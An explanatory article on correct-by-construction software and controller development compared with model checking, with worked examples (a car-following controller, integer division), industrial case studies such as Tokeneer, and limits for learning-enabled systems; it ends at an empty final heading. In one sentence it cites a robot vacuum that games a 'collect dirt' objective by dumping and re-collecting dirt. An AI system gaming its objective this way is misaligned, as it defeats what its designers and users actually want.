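# Correct-by-construction development: guarantees for learning-enabled systems without an explicit system model

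## Building a system with its proof, and verifying a model of it afterwards

Correct-by-construction development is a family of methods in software and control engineering that produce a system together with a guarantee that it meets its specification. A specification is a precise, usually mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, a sorting program must return its input in ascending order, and a lift must never move with its doors open. Most engineers instead build the system first and then look for faults through testing, review or, where a failure would be very serious, mathematical proof.

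The proofs come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs and machines as mathematical objects. In model-driven verification, engineers write a mathematical model of a finished design and check that model against the specification. In the constructive tradition, they break the design work into steps that each preserve or establish the specification, so the finished product comes with its guarantee. Both traditions are decades older than the current wave of machine learning. The choice between them matters more for learning-enabled systems, which contain at least one component whose behaviour engineers trained from data instead of writing it down. For such a component, engineers often have no explicit system model, meaning a written mathematical description of how the system or its surroundings behave, to use in a proof.

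### System, environment and specification

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a specification Φ, the property the system should have. The procedure outputs "yes" if S satisfies Φ when it runs in E, and "no" otherwise. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which Φ fails.

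The environment is everything outside the designed system that affects whether the specification holds. For a control program, it includes the physical process that the program acts on, such as a motor or a car, which engineers call the plant.

A small example makes the scheme concrete. A car follows another vehicle at a gap of x metres, and its controller acts once a second. Over that second the gap changes from x to

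x − u + w

where the controller picks the closing speed u, anywhere from −2 to 5, and the other driver contributes w, anywhere from −2 to 2. A negative w means that the vehicle ahead has slowed and the gap has shrunk. The gap must never fall below 10. In this example S is the rule by which the controller picks u, E is the formula together with the range of w, and Φ is the requirement on the gap. Engineers usually write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In linear temporal logic (LTL), the commonest kind, the requirement reads "always x ≥ 10".

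Suppose a designer proposes the rule u = x − 11, capped at 5, intending to close the gap to 11 metres and keep a one-metre margin.

### Checking a model of the finished system

Model checking is the best-known way to test such a rule mathematically. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France introduced it independently in the early 1980s. Until then, verifying a program had mostly meant writing a proof by hand, and even a short program could need a long proof, as Emerson recalls in the trio's Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009). Model checking replaces the hand-written proof with an exhaustive search. *Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) divides the work into modelling, running and analysis phases.

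In the modelling phase, the engineer describes the system as a finite set of states, with arrows showing which state can follow which, and writes the property in temporal logic. If the car example is limited to whole-number gaps, each gap is a state with five arrows leaving it, one for each whole value of w. At a gap of 30, the rule gives u = 5, so the arrows lead to 23, 24, 25, 26 and 27.

In the running phase, the model checker starts from the initial state, follows every arrow and records every state it reaches. It stops when it finds a violation or no new states remain. Starting from 30, the search soon finds the sequence 30, 23, 16, 9, in which the vehicle ahead slows as much as it can for three seconds in a row. The same fault can also occur in a single step. At a gap of 12 the rule gives u = 1, and with w = −2 the next gap is 9.

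In the analysis phase, the engineer replays that sequence, decides whether the fault lies in the design, the model or the property, changes whichever it is, and runs the checker again.

Because the search is exhaustive, it catches faults that a tester would find only by luck. Katoen gives the example of three small processes that share a variable. One adds 1 to it when it is below 200, another subtracts 1 when it is above 0, and the last resets it to 0 when it equals 200. The variable can reach −1, although these checks seem to keep it between 0 and 200. This happens when the subtracting process reads the value 200 and the resetting process sets the variable to 0 before the subtraction takes place. Ordinary test runs might never produce this timing.

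Exhaustive checking runs into what Clarke calls the state explosion problem. A system of n parallel processes with m states each can have mⁿ states, and a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ. Listing states one at a time may be enough for systems with about a million states. Researchers raised the limit past 10²⁰, and later past 10¹²⁰, by storing sets of states as compact logical formulas. Another remedy is abstraction, in which the checker works on a smaller model that covers all behaviour of the original. If nothing bad can happen in the smaller model, the same is true of the original. But a counterexample in the smaller model may be an artefact of the simplification, in which case the tool has to refine the model and try again.

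A check is only as good as the system model, which Katoen lists among the method's drawbacks. In the joint lecture, Sifakis asks for faithful models, where any property that holds for the model also holds for the real system. This is relatively easy for digital circuits, because tools can generate an exact model from the design description. For programs, someone must first define the meaning of the programming language, which takes considerable work for C or Java. Sifakis wrote in 2009 that nobody knew how to build equally detailed faithful models of systems that combine hardware and software.

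In the car example, suppose the engineer wrongly believes that the other driver can change the gap by at most 1 metre a second, and so limits w to between −1 and 1 in the model. Starting from 30, the checker now visits seventeen gaps, none below 10, and reports that the rule is safe. The rule is also safe in the model for fractional gaps, because from any gap of at least 10 the next gap is at least 11 + w, which is never below 10 when w is at least −1. But on the road w can be −2, so the gap can still fall to 9.

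### Constructing the system together with its proof

ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues (2025), in *X-by-Construction Meets AI*, define correctness-by-construction as a stepwise process of refinement from specification to code. Testing afterwards serves to validate the process; it is no longer the way to find bugs. In the classical style of the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a programmer starts with the specification and a placeholder where the program should be, and replaces the placeholder with smaller and more concrete pieces according to fixed refinement rules. Each replacement creates a proof obligation, a small mathematical statement that the programmer must prove before the step counts. Once the last placeholder has gone and the last obligation has a proof, the program is complete and so is the argument for its correctness.

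Controllers lend themselves to a similar treatment. The designer of the car's rule need not guess a rule and have it checked. The designer can start from the requirement and solve for u. The next gap must be at least 10 for every w that the other driver might contribute:

x − u + w ≥ 10 for all permitted w.

If the engineer again believes that w never goes below −1, the worst case is x − u − 1 ≥ 10, which gives u ≤ x − 11. A permitted choice always exists, since at the smallest allowed gap of 10 the condition asks for u ≤ −1 and the car can manage −2. The fastest closing speed that satisfies the condition is therefore u = x − 11, capped at 5. This is the very rule that the model checker refuted under the true range of w, and it now comes with a valid proof. The proof rests on a false premise, and no amount of care in the later steps would have exposed it. (The true range leads by the same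 route to a slightly more cautious rule.)

So construction gives no protection against a wrong assumption about the other driver. Its main advantage is that a designer's own mistakes are found earlier and are easier to locate. When a finished program fails verification, someone has to trace the failure back to the error that caused it, whereas an error made during construction leaves a proof obligation that can't be proved at a specific step.

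In *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2020) tried to observe this difference in practice. Ten students in a software quality course each wrote two programs of under ten lines, with up to half an hour for each. They wrote one with CorC, which leads the user through refinement steps, and the other with KeY, which checks a completed Java program. CorC uses KeY to discharge its proof obligations, so the two tools had comparable proving power.

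| Outcome, out of ten programs with each tool | KeY (check afterwards) | CorC (construct) |
|---|---|---|
| Code without defects | 8 | 4 |
| Code that the participant also managed to verify | 2 | 3 |
| Program left incomplete | 0 | 2 |

Participants using KeY ran the verifier only once they had a whole program, whereas with CorC some began checking parts of a program while the rest was still missing. Most participants judged CorC the better tool for avoiding or fixing defects because it tied each problem to a single statement, but they produced worse code with it. When verification failed with either method, the usual cause was a weak loop invariant, the condition that must hold before a loop starts and after every pass through it. The evidence is limited because the study covered only ten students and two toy exercises, and the participants knew Java better than CorC. It gives some support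 to the claim that construction localises errors, but does not show that beginners make fewer of them.

Sifakis and Emerson also disagree, in the same Turing lecture, about how engineers ought to work. Sifakis points to electrical engineering, where Kirchhoff's laws let a designer build a circuit that has the required properties from the start, and regards computing's dependence on checking afterwards as a sign of a less mature discipline. Emerson grants that developing a program together with its proof has merits but notes that it is hard to automate. In Emerson's account, industry adopted model checking partly because it separated design from verification, so a development team could continue designing while verification engineers looked for bugs independently.

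The table below sets the approaches side by side.

| | Model-driven verification | Correct-by-construction development |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers model | The finished system and its environment | The environment; the system itself comes out of the design steps |
| When errors appear | After the design is complete, as a counterexample or a failed proof | During design, as a step whose obligation has no proof, or as a requirement that no design can meet |
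| What a change makes them redo | Update the model, then repeat the check | Repeat the changed step and every step that relied on it; a changed assumption about the environment can reach all of them |
| What they trust | That the model matches the real system and its environment; the specification; the checking tool | The assumptions about the environment; the specification; the design rules and proof tools; the compiler and hardware |

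*Correctness-by-Construction and Post-hoc Verification*, by ter Beek, Hähnle and Schaefer, observes that many newer techniques mix elements of both approaches, although people have traditionally seen them as opposing views. CorC, for example, combines them by using a post-hoc verifier to check each refinement step.

### The artefact and its environment

Most claims about "model-free" guarantees depend on the distinction in the first row of the table. A designer who constructs a system does not need to model the finished system, because its correctness follows from the steps that produced it. The designer still needs assumptions about what the system will encounter when it runs.

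Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrate this with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The controlling program cannot enforce this directly, because it cannot detect entries or make anyone insert a coin. It can only lock and unlock the barrier, and detect coins and pushes. To turn the zoo's requirement into instructions for the program, the designer must use facts about the turnstile: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, the next visitor cannot push until the previous one has gone through, and nobody can push while the barrier is locked. Whether these facts hold does not depend on the program. If visitors can climb over the barrier, entries can exceed payments even if the program is correct.

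Jackson and Zave compare this with ordinary program refinement and say the two differ in what justifies each step. A programmer who refines a specification into code ultimately justifies the steps by the properties of the computer, while an engineer who refines a requirement about the world into a specification for a machine justifies them by the properties of the environment. Relying on the computer's properties is usually safe because computers are artefacts with precise manuals, but no manual describes how zoo visitors or other drivers behave.

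In *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016) translated requirements from an international standard for cruise control into linear temporal logic (LTL) and computed controllers that provably satisfy them. The proof models the car as a point mass on a straight road, with the combined force of engine and brakes limited to between −0.3 and 0.2 times the car's weight. It assumes that the speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead stay within fixed ranges, and that the radar detects at most one such vehicle at a time. It also assumes limits on how other cars cut in, because no controller can prevent a collision if a slow car pulls in directly in front of a fast one.

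These conditions are all stated explicitly, which Nilsson and colleagues count as a benefit. Since the software meets its specification by design, testing can concentrate on whether the assumptions are realistic and whether the specification captures what people wanted. They ran their controllers on an industrial vehicle simulator with more than 30 continuous state variables, and the simulated car closely tracked the simple model. This is good evidence for the point-mass model in the situations they simulated, but it is a different kind of evidence from the proof and does not cover how real drivers behave. They also point out that their version of LTL covers only the sampling times, so small violations could occur in between unless the designer tightens the safe limits. The model in the running example has the same gap, since it does not describe what happens within a second.

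When the vehicle parameters change, the first of the two methods has to recompute its finite abstraction, a simplified version of the car with finitely many states. Recomputing it is the slowest part of the process. The second method calculates directly with sets of speeds and distances, and redoing that calculation takes very little time.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) note in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that every verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified agent can therefore still fail if φ is false, as with the wrong bound on w, or if ψ is the wrong set of requirements. Their example of wrong requirements is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can comply by emptying its container onto the floor and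 cleaning up the same dirt again. A constructed system can fail in either way too, because construction also starts from φ and ψ.

Some proposals for advanced AI accept this openly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a family of approaches that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. One of their core components is a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world. To deal with doubtful assumptions, Seshia and colleagues suggest finding ones that are sufficient for the specification and that the system can monitor while it runs. The car, for example, would measure w each second. A reading of −1.5 would show that the engineer's bound was wrong and that the proof no longer applied, perhaps in time to hand control to the driver.

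### Why learned components are hard to model

Seshia and colleagues remark that in a traditional application of formal methods, the system S is precisely known, as a program in C or a circuit in a hardware description language. A trained neural network is in one sense known just as precisely, since anyone with the file can read every number in it, but that description is hard to use. In *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024) give three reasons why such networks are hard to analyse: they can have millions of parameters, they lack a formal specification, and they are sensitive to small changes in the environment.

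The size of the inputs also makes verification harder. For a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four million digits. Special-purpose neural-network verifiers avoid listing inputs one by one, but they still need a property to check.

For many learned components, nobody can write that property down. Specifying it for a network that picks out pedestrians would require a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like in an image, and engineers train networks for the task because they have no such definition. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole vehicle instead. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and does not refer to the network, but a proof about the vehicle must then account for whatever the network gets wrong.

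A real car has only an estimate of x, perhaps from a camera and a neural network, whereas the running example assumes the exact value. If the gap is 12 and the network reports 14, the designer's rule picks u = 3, and the next gap is 9 even if the other driver's contribution is zero.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) identifies three assumptions behind existing proofs about cars, trains and aircraft. The proofs assume that the system knows the positions of all relevant objects, at least within some margin of error, that the designer knows what every agent might do in each state, and that the designer has equations of motion accurate enough to predict the effects. For example, a textbook proof that a car will stop before a stop sign takes the sign's position as given, although an actual car has to find the sign first.

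The environment is no easier to model than the network. According to Seshia and colleagues, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. The usual remedy is to let the modelled environment do anything conceivable. This works for device drivers, but for a car in city traffic it produces so many spurious alarms that the check becomes useless, because some conceivable manoeuvre by other drivers nearly always ends in a crash. If the component goes on learning after deployment, S itself also changes, so a proof about one version does not carry over to the next.

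Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid modelling the network's internals by replacing it with an abstraction, either a worst-case description of its possible outputs or a probabilistic one. They use an ordinary model checker to derive a condition on the outputs that would keep the whole system safe, and they monitor the real network's outputs against this condition.

### Proofs, and guarantees with ε and β

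A proof covers every case that its assumptions admit. The calculation for the car holds for all gaps of 10 or more and all permitted values of w, including combinations that no one has tried. When engineers cannot write down the assumptions, they cannot prove this kind of statement, so they turn to data. Ter Beek and colleagues describe this shift for systems with AI components. They consider correctness at design time difficult if not impossible to ensure for such systems, but probabilistic reasoning can instead offer guarantees that hold with high probability.

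Such a statistical guarantee contains two numbers. The violation level ε (epsilon) is the largest probability of failure on a new case that the guarantee allows. The confidence 1 − β (beta) is the probability, over the random choice of data, that the resulting guarantee is true. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, on average at least 95 of every 100 data collections yield a true guarantee that a new case fails with probability at most 1%. Computer scientists call this a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, where "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε. Some authors write δ for β.

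In the simplest version, engineers fix the car's rule, run it on N independent drives and see no failure. If the true failure probability per drive were above ε, the chance of seeing no failure would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, so they choose N large enough to bring that bound down to β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this takes 299 drives. Raising the confidence by lowering β to one in a million increases the number only to 1,375, but lowering ε to one in ten thousand, with β still at 0.05, increases it to about 30,000.

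Suppose that on one drive in 200, the vehicle ahead brakes hard enough at the wrong moment to expose the fault in the rule. The chance that 299 drives show no failure is then about 22%. If that happens, the engineers report a failure probability of at most 1%, which is correct because the true figure is 0.5%, even though the model checker rejected the same rule outright. A statistical guarantee allows both known and unknown faults if they are rare enough, and how rare they need to be depends on how much the car is used. At a failure rate of exactly 1% per drive, a car that makes 100 independent drives has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

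The arithmetic also depends on an assumption about the environment, which is that the new drives come from the same population as the recorded ones. Records from dry summer roads therefore support no conclusions about driving on ice.

Researchers dispute how far this approach can go. Russell and colleagues judged in 2015 that PAC bounds mostly applied to somewhat unrealistic settings and required prohibitively large samples even there. Fulton and colleagues go further and call a purely statistical safety case for self-driving cars intractable, because the cars would have to drive too far and because even a slight change to the system would require certifying it again. The arithmetic above supports their view for very small ε. It is less discouraging where a failure does little harm or where a simulator can supply millions of cases, provided that someone can vouch for the simulator.

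A single guarantee can also combine proof and statistics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, favours such a guarantee over red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Red-teaming gives very little assurance about cases the testers didn't try. The preferred guarantee covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions and keeps the probability of an unsafe course of events below a fixed percentage for each one. This is stronger than a PAC guarantee, which bounds the average over cases and would allow a system to always fail under one rare condition. It also requires more, because someone has to specify which starting conditions belong to the family and how events unfold from each of them.

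## Deriving a program from its specification

Program derivation is the oldest way of constructing software together with its proof. The programmer specifies what the program must achieve and calculates the code from that specification. In 1969 Tony Hoare provided the underlying logic, a set of rules for reasoning about program text that built on Robert Floyd's work on flowcharts. In the mid-1970s Edsger Dijkstra showed that programmers could use such rules to derive a program as well as to check one, and David Gries's textbook *The Science of Programming* (1981) brought the technique to students. Ralph-Johan Back, in his 1978 doctoral thesis, and later Carroll Morgan developed a theory of refinement that treats specifications and programs as the same kind of object, so that a programmer can turn a specification into a program step by step.

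### Triples, preconditions and refinement

A Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}, means that if the precondition P holds when the program S starts, then S terminates and the postcondition Q holds at the end. P and Q are conditions on the program's variables. Hoare's original version did not cover termination, which needed a separate argument. For example, {x ≥ 20} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 10} is a true triple, where ":=" means "becomes".

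That precondition is stricter than it needs to be, since any x of at least 9 would do. Dijkstra's weakest precondition, wp(S, Q), is the least demanding condition under which S is sure to terminate with Q true. A triple {P} S {Q} holds exactly when P implies wp(S, Q). For an assignment, a programmer finds the weakest precondition by substitution:

wp(x := E, Q) = Q with E in place of every x

Substituting x + 1 for x in "x ≥ 10" gives x + 1 ≥ 10, or x ≥ 9. This calculation works backwards from the desired result to what must be true beforehand. The designer of the car's controller did the same. One second of driving amounts to the assignment x := x − u + w, so the designer substituted x − u + w for x in "x ≥ 10" and solved x − u + w ≥ 10 for u.

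Runge, Bordis and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming*, list eight rules for building larger programs in this style. Most of the work falls to the rules for sequence, choice and loop:

- Sequence: to get from P to Q with S followed by T, find an intermediate condition M such that {P} S {M} and {M} T {Q} both hold.
- Choice: give each branch a guard, a test that must be true for the branch to run. Whenever P holds, at least one guard must hold too, and every branch must lead from P and its own guard to Q.
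- Loop: to repeat a body S for as long as a guard G holds, find an invariant I and a variant V, which is a whole number computed from the variables. P must imply I, and S must preserve I whenever G is true. Once G is false, I must be enough to imply Q. Each pass must also lower V without taking it below zero, so the loop cannot run forever.

A program T refines S if T meets every specification that S meets. In symbols, wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q) for every Q. In the theory of Back and Morgan, S may itself be a bare specification, "given P, achieve Q", which no computer can run. A programmer can refine it by weakening the precondition, so that the program works in more situations, or by strengthening the postcondition. For example, "return a divisor of n greater than 1" may become "return the smallest divisor of n greater than 1", and a caller who needed any such divisor still gets one. Programmers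 can work in small steps because a refinement of a refinement also refines the original, and because refining one part of a program refines the whole.

### Integer division, derived

Suppose a machine can add, subtract and compare whole numbers but not divide them. Given a ≥ 0 and b > 0, the task is to find a quotient q and a remainder r such that

a = q·b + r, 0 ≤ r and r < b.

The program may change only q and r. Without that restriction, a useless program that sets q, r and a to 0 and b to 1 would satisfy all three conditions.

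The programmer first looks for an invariant, and a standard trick is to drop one part of the postcondition. The first two parts are easy to satisfy together, by taking q = 0 and r = a. The difficulty lies in "r < b". So the programmer drops that part and keeps the rest as the invariant I:

a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r

Substituting the starting values into I gives a = 0·b + a and 0 ≤ a. The first is always true and the second is part of the precondition, so I holds after the initialisation.

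The guard is the negation of r < b, the condition the programmer dropped from the postcondition, so the loop continues while r ≥ b. When the loop stops, I and r < b both hold, and together they are the postcondition.

The body has to bring r closer to falling below b, and subtracting b is an obvious way to do that. But if r changes, q must change as well, or the equation in I breaks. Let q increase by an unknown amount k. By substitution, the new values satisfy the equation if

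a = (q + k)·b + (r − b), which is the same as a = q·b + r + (k − 1)·b.

Since a = q·b + r already holds, (k − 1)·b must be zero. b is positive, so k must be 1. The programmer has therefore calculated the statement q := q + 1 instead of guessing it. The other half of the invariant becomes 0 ≤ r − b, or r ≥ b, which the guard ensures.

To prove termination, we can use r as the variant. Each pass lowers r by b, which is at least 1, and r never drops below zero. The precondition b > 0 is needed here too, because with b = 0 the guard would always be true and the loop would never end.

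The finished program is

```
q := 0; r := a;
while r ≥ b do
    q := q + 1; r := r − b
```

With a = 17 and b = 5, it goes through these states:

| Passes completed | q | r | q·5 + r | Is r ≥ 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | no, stop |

The result is 17 = 3·5 + 2. The fourth column never changes during this run. One run proves little, but the derivation established that the column stays constant during a run for any permitted a and b.

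If the programmer had written the guard as r > b, a test dividing 17 by 5 would still have passed. The derivation would have failed, because the loop would stop with r ≤ b, which does not imply r < b. For example, dividing 10 by 5 would wrongly end with q = 1 and r = 5.

Someone still had to decide which part of the postcondition to drop and think of subtracting b, because the rules did not supply those steps. The program is slow, since dividing a billion by 1 takes a billion passes. A faster version that subtracts larger multiples of b would satisfy the same specification, which contains no requirement about speed.

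### The B method, Event-B and SPARK

Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method applies the same ideas to programs too large to derive by hand one assignment at a time, such as train-control systems. Its software generates the proof obligations and helps prove them. Development starts from an abstract machine, which consists of data, an invariant on the data and a set of operations. As *Foundations of the B Method* explains, engineers must prove that every operation preserves the invariant. Each refinement adds a gluing invariant, which relates the more concrete data to the abstract data.

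In a program that tracks trains, the abstract machine might hold a set called "occupied", containing the sections of track that have a train on them, with an operation that adds section s to the set when a train arrives there. The next refinement replaces the set with an array of true/false entries, one per section. The gluing invariant is that section i belongs to the set exactly when entry i of the array is true. The concrete operation sets entry s to true. The engineer must show that if the set and array match before this operation, some permitted abstract operation makes them match afterwards. Adding s to the set does so. If the programmer had set entry s + 1 by mistake, the proof would fail at this step, before any train ran. Engineers can still use sets to reason about the rest of the design.

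After the last refinement, only simple constructs remain, and a translator turns them into Ada or C. The translator and the compiler belong to the trusted base, the unverified tools and assumptions on which the proof depends. Projects such as CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, have since shown how to reduce this base.

In the mid-1990s, Event-B extended the approach from software to whole systems, which may include hardware and other equipment. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) traces Event-B to a merger of B with Action Systems, an academic project from Finland. An Event-B model consists of events, each of which can happen whenever its guard is true. An event can be a program step or a train entering a section, so engineers can write their assumptions about the environment into the same model as the software and refine both together. As with the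 cruise controller, this does not establish whether those assumptions are true.

The British company Praxis used the name "Correctness by Construction" for a looser process. Its engineers wrote a specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and refined it into a design. They then coded the critical parts in SPARK, a subset of Ada with annotations that state what each part of the program should do. SPARK excludes ambiguous language features, and its tools check for errors such as uninitialised variables and prove properties of the code. Runge, Bordis and colleagues warn against confusing this process with Dijkstra's. Praxis used formal modelling and analysis at several stages to catch defects early, whereas in Dijkstra's method developers add each statement by applying a refinement rule. Good results from Praxis projects are therefore evidence for the whole engineering process, and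 only partly for program derivation.

### What three industrial projects achieved

The best-known B project is the safety software for line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Praxis built the certification authority for MULTOS, a smart-card operating system. This authority issues the digital certificates that cards need before they can load applications. As a demonstration for the US National Security Agency, Praxis also built part of Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room by smart card and fingerprint.

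| | Métro line 14 | MULTOS certification authority | Tokeneer core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | B | Z and SPARK, with other languages | Z and SPARK |
| Size of code | 86,000 lines of Ada | about 100,000 lines | 9,939 lines |
| Effort | 7 person-months for the proofs that needed human help | 28 lines per person-day | 260 person-days, or 38 lines per person-day |
| Defects found later | none reported | 4 in the first year | 4 or 5, depending on the count |

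For line 14, engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B models and generated the Ada code from them. Abrial counts about 27,800 proof obligations from these models, roughly 8% of which needed a person to guide the prover. The engineers detected no bugs after finishing the proofs, including during functional testing.

Automation improved with the next large system, the shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport. According to *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021), an automatic refinement tool wrote 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B, and the resulting program had 158,000 lines of Ada. The prover's basic setting dealt with 89% of the 43,600 proof obligations. People had to guide the proofs of only about 3%, a smaller number than for line 14, even though the program was almost twice the size.

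These projects show that refinement works at the scale of a real safety system, but not that it produced fewer defects than another method would have. No second team built the same software conventionally, and railway suppliers test and review such software heavily whatever method they use. A report of "no bugs detected" also depends on how hard people looked, and outsiders could not inspect the code.

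Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman reported the MULTOS figures for Praxis in 2002. Four defects in 100,000 lines is 0.04 per thousand, but that rate covers all the code, and only about a third of it was in SPARK. Experienced engineers, careful requirements work and thorough testing may account for much of the result. The project does show that a commercial customer could get a system of this quality at an ordinary price, at least from Praxis.

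The NSA commissioned Tokeneer to measure productivity and defects under controlled conditions, although it too had no comparison group. In *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006) report that specification took 12% of the 260 person-days, design 15%, coding and proof of the core 29%, and system testing 4%. They caution that the testing share is unusually low because a separate company, SPRE, did much of the testing and its hours are not in the total. On other Praxis projects, testing takes about 25%.

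SPRE simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks and found two omissions from the user manual but no software failures within the project's scope. Barnes and colleagues concluded with 90% confidence that the reliability exceeded 0.9999 for the patterns of use that SPRE had defined. This adds a statistical guarantee, with ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, to the proofs. At that point, no defects had been recorded since delivery.

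### The defects in Tokeneer

In 2008 the NSA released the whole archive, including specifications, proofs and code, so anyone could search it for mistakes. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (Spinellis, 2008) reports an apparent logic error, found in less than an hour in the second file opened. The program keeps a flag that should become true when something goes wrong with the audit log. After deleting a log file, the code combines the old flag with the result of the deletion using "and" where it needed "or". A successful deletion therefore erases the record of an earlier fault, and a failed deletion goes unrecorded if no fault came before it. Spinellis also criticises repetitive code, such as a table that spells out 17 numbered file names, and notes that it inflates the productivity figure.

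The developers found another fault themselves while preparing the release. The program reads a duration from a file and multiplies it by ten before checking that it lies between 0 and 200 seconds, so a huge value can cause an integer overflow and crash the program. A security officer could exploit this to disable the system, perhaps with the door open. The proof tools could generate a proof obligation that exposed the problem, but the original team had used a setting that left out overflow checks because the provers of the time handled them poorly.

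Newer analysis tools then found a copying mistake in a procedure whose postcondition was "true". Every program that terminates satisfies that postcondition, so the proof had been trivial. A compiler warning revealed a wrong variable name in code that Praxis had hidden from the SPARK tools because it used a feature outside the SPARK subset. The longer count also includes a branch that can never run, which is hardly a bug. *Tokeneer*, the project page of AdaCore, which now maintains the SPARK tools, gives the total as four.

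The overflow, copying and variable-name faults occurred where the team had proved nothing, or had proved a statement with no content. None of them came from an incorrect proof. A claim that software is "proved" therefore means little without a list of the properties proved and the code they cover. Better tools have since reduced how much is left unproved. AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) reports that engineers reduced the unproved checks in a translated version of the code from 234 to 39, and justified the remaining ones by hand. They also planted four vulnerabilities, including a back door and a buffer overflow, and the tools detected all of them.

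Other weaknesses lay outside the code. A research team that tested Tokeneer against its security requirements found nine anomalies. In one scenario, the door stays unlocked briefly after an authorised employee enters. A colleague without permission then presents a card and a fingerprint, overlooks both error messages and walks in. Tokeneer's door relied on people not following each other, unlike Jackson and Zave's zoo turnstile, which physically lets only one visitor through at a time.

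Tokeneer is still in one respect the most informative of the three cases, because outsiders could examine everything. Four or five defects in nearly 10,000 lines, after years of scrutiny by people with new tools, is a good record. Barnes and colleagues left open whether the process would scale to very large systems and whether anyone outside Praxis could follow it. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) still ask similar questions in their survey of verified systems: how large a system formal verification can handle, what special training developers need, and what extra costs it brings.

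### Students, invariants and step size

The experiment by Runge and colleagues is relevant to the question of training. Ten students tried both constructing programs in CorC and checking them afterwards in KeY. One of the two exercises was the division problem above. The students received the precondition and postcondition and had to find the code and the invariant without using division. The researchers saved a snapshot at every verification attempt, 347 in all.

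The snapshots show that the students struggled with the invariant. With KeY, nobody verified a program at the first attempt, although six of the ten had written a correct one by then. In the division exercise, one cause was an invariant that did not cover the case where the two inputs are equal. In the other exercise, finding the largest element of an array, one student began with a correct program and then repeatedly reversed the direction of the search, although only the invariant was wrong. Another program went through as many as ten correct versions without a proof. However, every program whose specification and invariants were correct was free of defects.

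Students changed their code less with CorC than with KeY. Excluding the worst programs, they removed 12 of 15 defects with CorC and 3 of 4 with KeY. These proportions are similar, so CorC's better localisation of errors did not clearly help students fix more of them. Five students said they would use CorC for verification, and four chose KeY. The small number of participants and two design flaws limit the conclusions. Students chose their own seats, which led to groups of six and four, and everyone did the exercises in the same order. An earlier paper, *Tool Support for Correctness-by-Construction* (Runge, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), found that CorC shortened verification time on standard examples, but the tool's developers ran that test, and it is weak evidence about beginners.

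Students may struggle with classic refinement partly because every statement needs its own rule. One remedy is to combine refinement with post-hoc verification. In CbC-Block, proposed by Runge, Bordis and colleagues, a programmer can fill a gap in the program with a whole block of ordinary code. The block has its own precondition and postcondition, and a verifier checks it as a whole. *Traits for Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Potanin and colleagues, 2022) presents TraitCbC, which needs no special refinement rules. A gap in TraitCbC is a method with a specification but no code. The programmer later supplies a method with code, and a verifier checks the code against that method's own specification. When the two methods are joined, the language checks that the new one accepts at least the inputs the gap allowed (refinement's weaker precondition) and guarantees at least the results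 the gap required (its stronger postcondition).

A programmer who leaves no gaps is doing ordinary post-hoc verification, and one who leaves a gap at every statement is close to Dijkstra's method. Choosing between the two traditions then largely means choosing a step size. This view seems more useful than treating them as rivals, since a programmer can take small steps in the difficult parts and large ones elsewhere. Programmers still have to find an invariant, and they have begun to hand that task to language models.

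### Security and other properties

The division program met its specification but was slow. Ter Beek and colleagues use the term "X-by-construction" for methods that extend refinement to properties like speed, where X can be security, reliability, energy consumption or another such property. The name dates from a 2018 conference track, two years after a track on whether construction and post-hoc verification were "friends or foes". Later tracks added probability, runtime monitoring and, in 2024, artificial intelligence.

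Such properties need their own rules because ordinary refinement can destroy them. Suppose a specification requires only that a program output 0 or 1. A program that outputs one bit of a secret key refines this specification but leaks the bit. A security-by-construction method must forbid this step, for example by tracking which outputs depend on which inputs, as SPARK's information-flow analysis does. A method by Bloem and colleagues, introduced by ter Beek and colleagues, starts earlier, with the architecture. It analyses a design for threats and suggests structural changes that would remove them.

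### Where refinement stops

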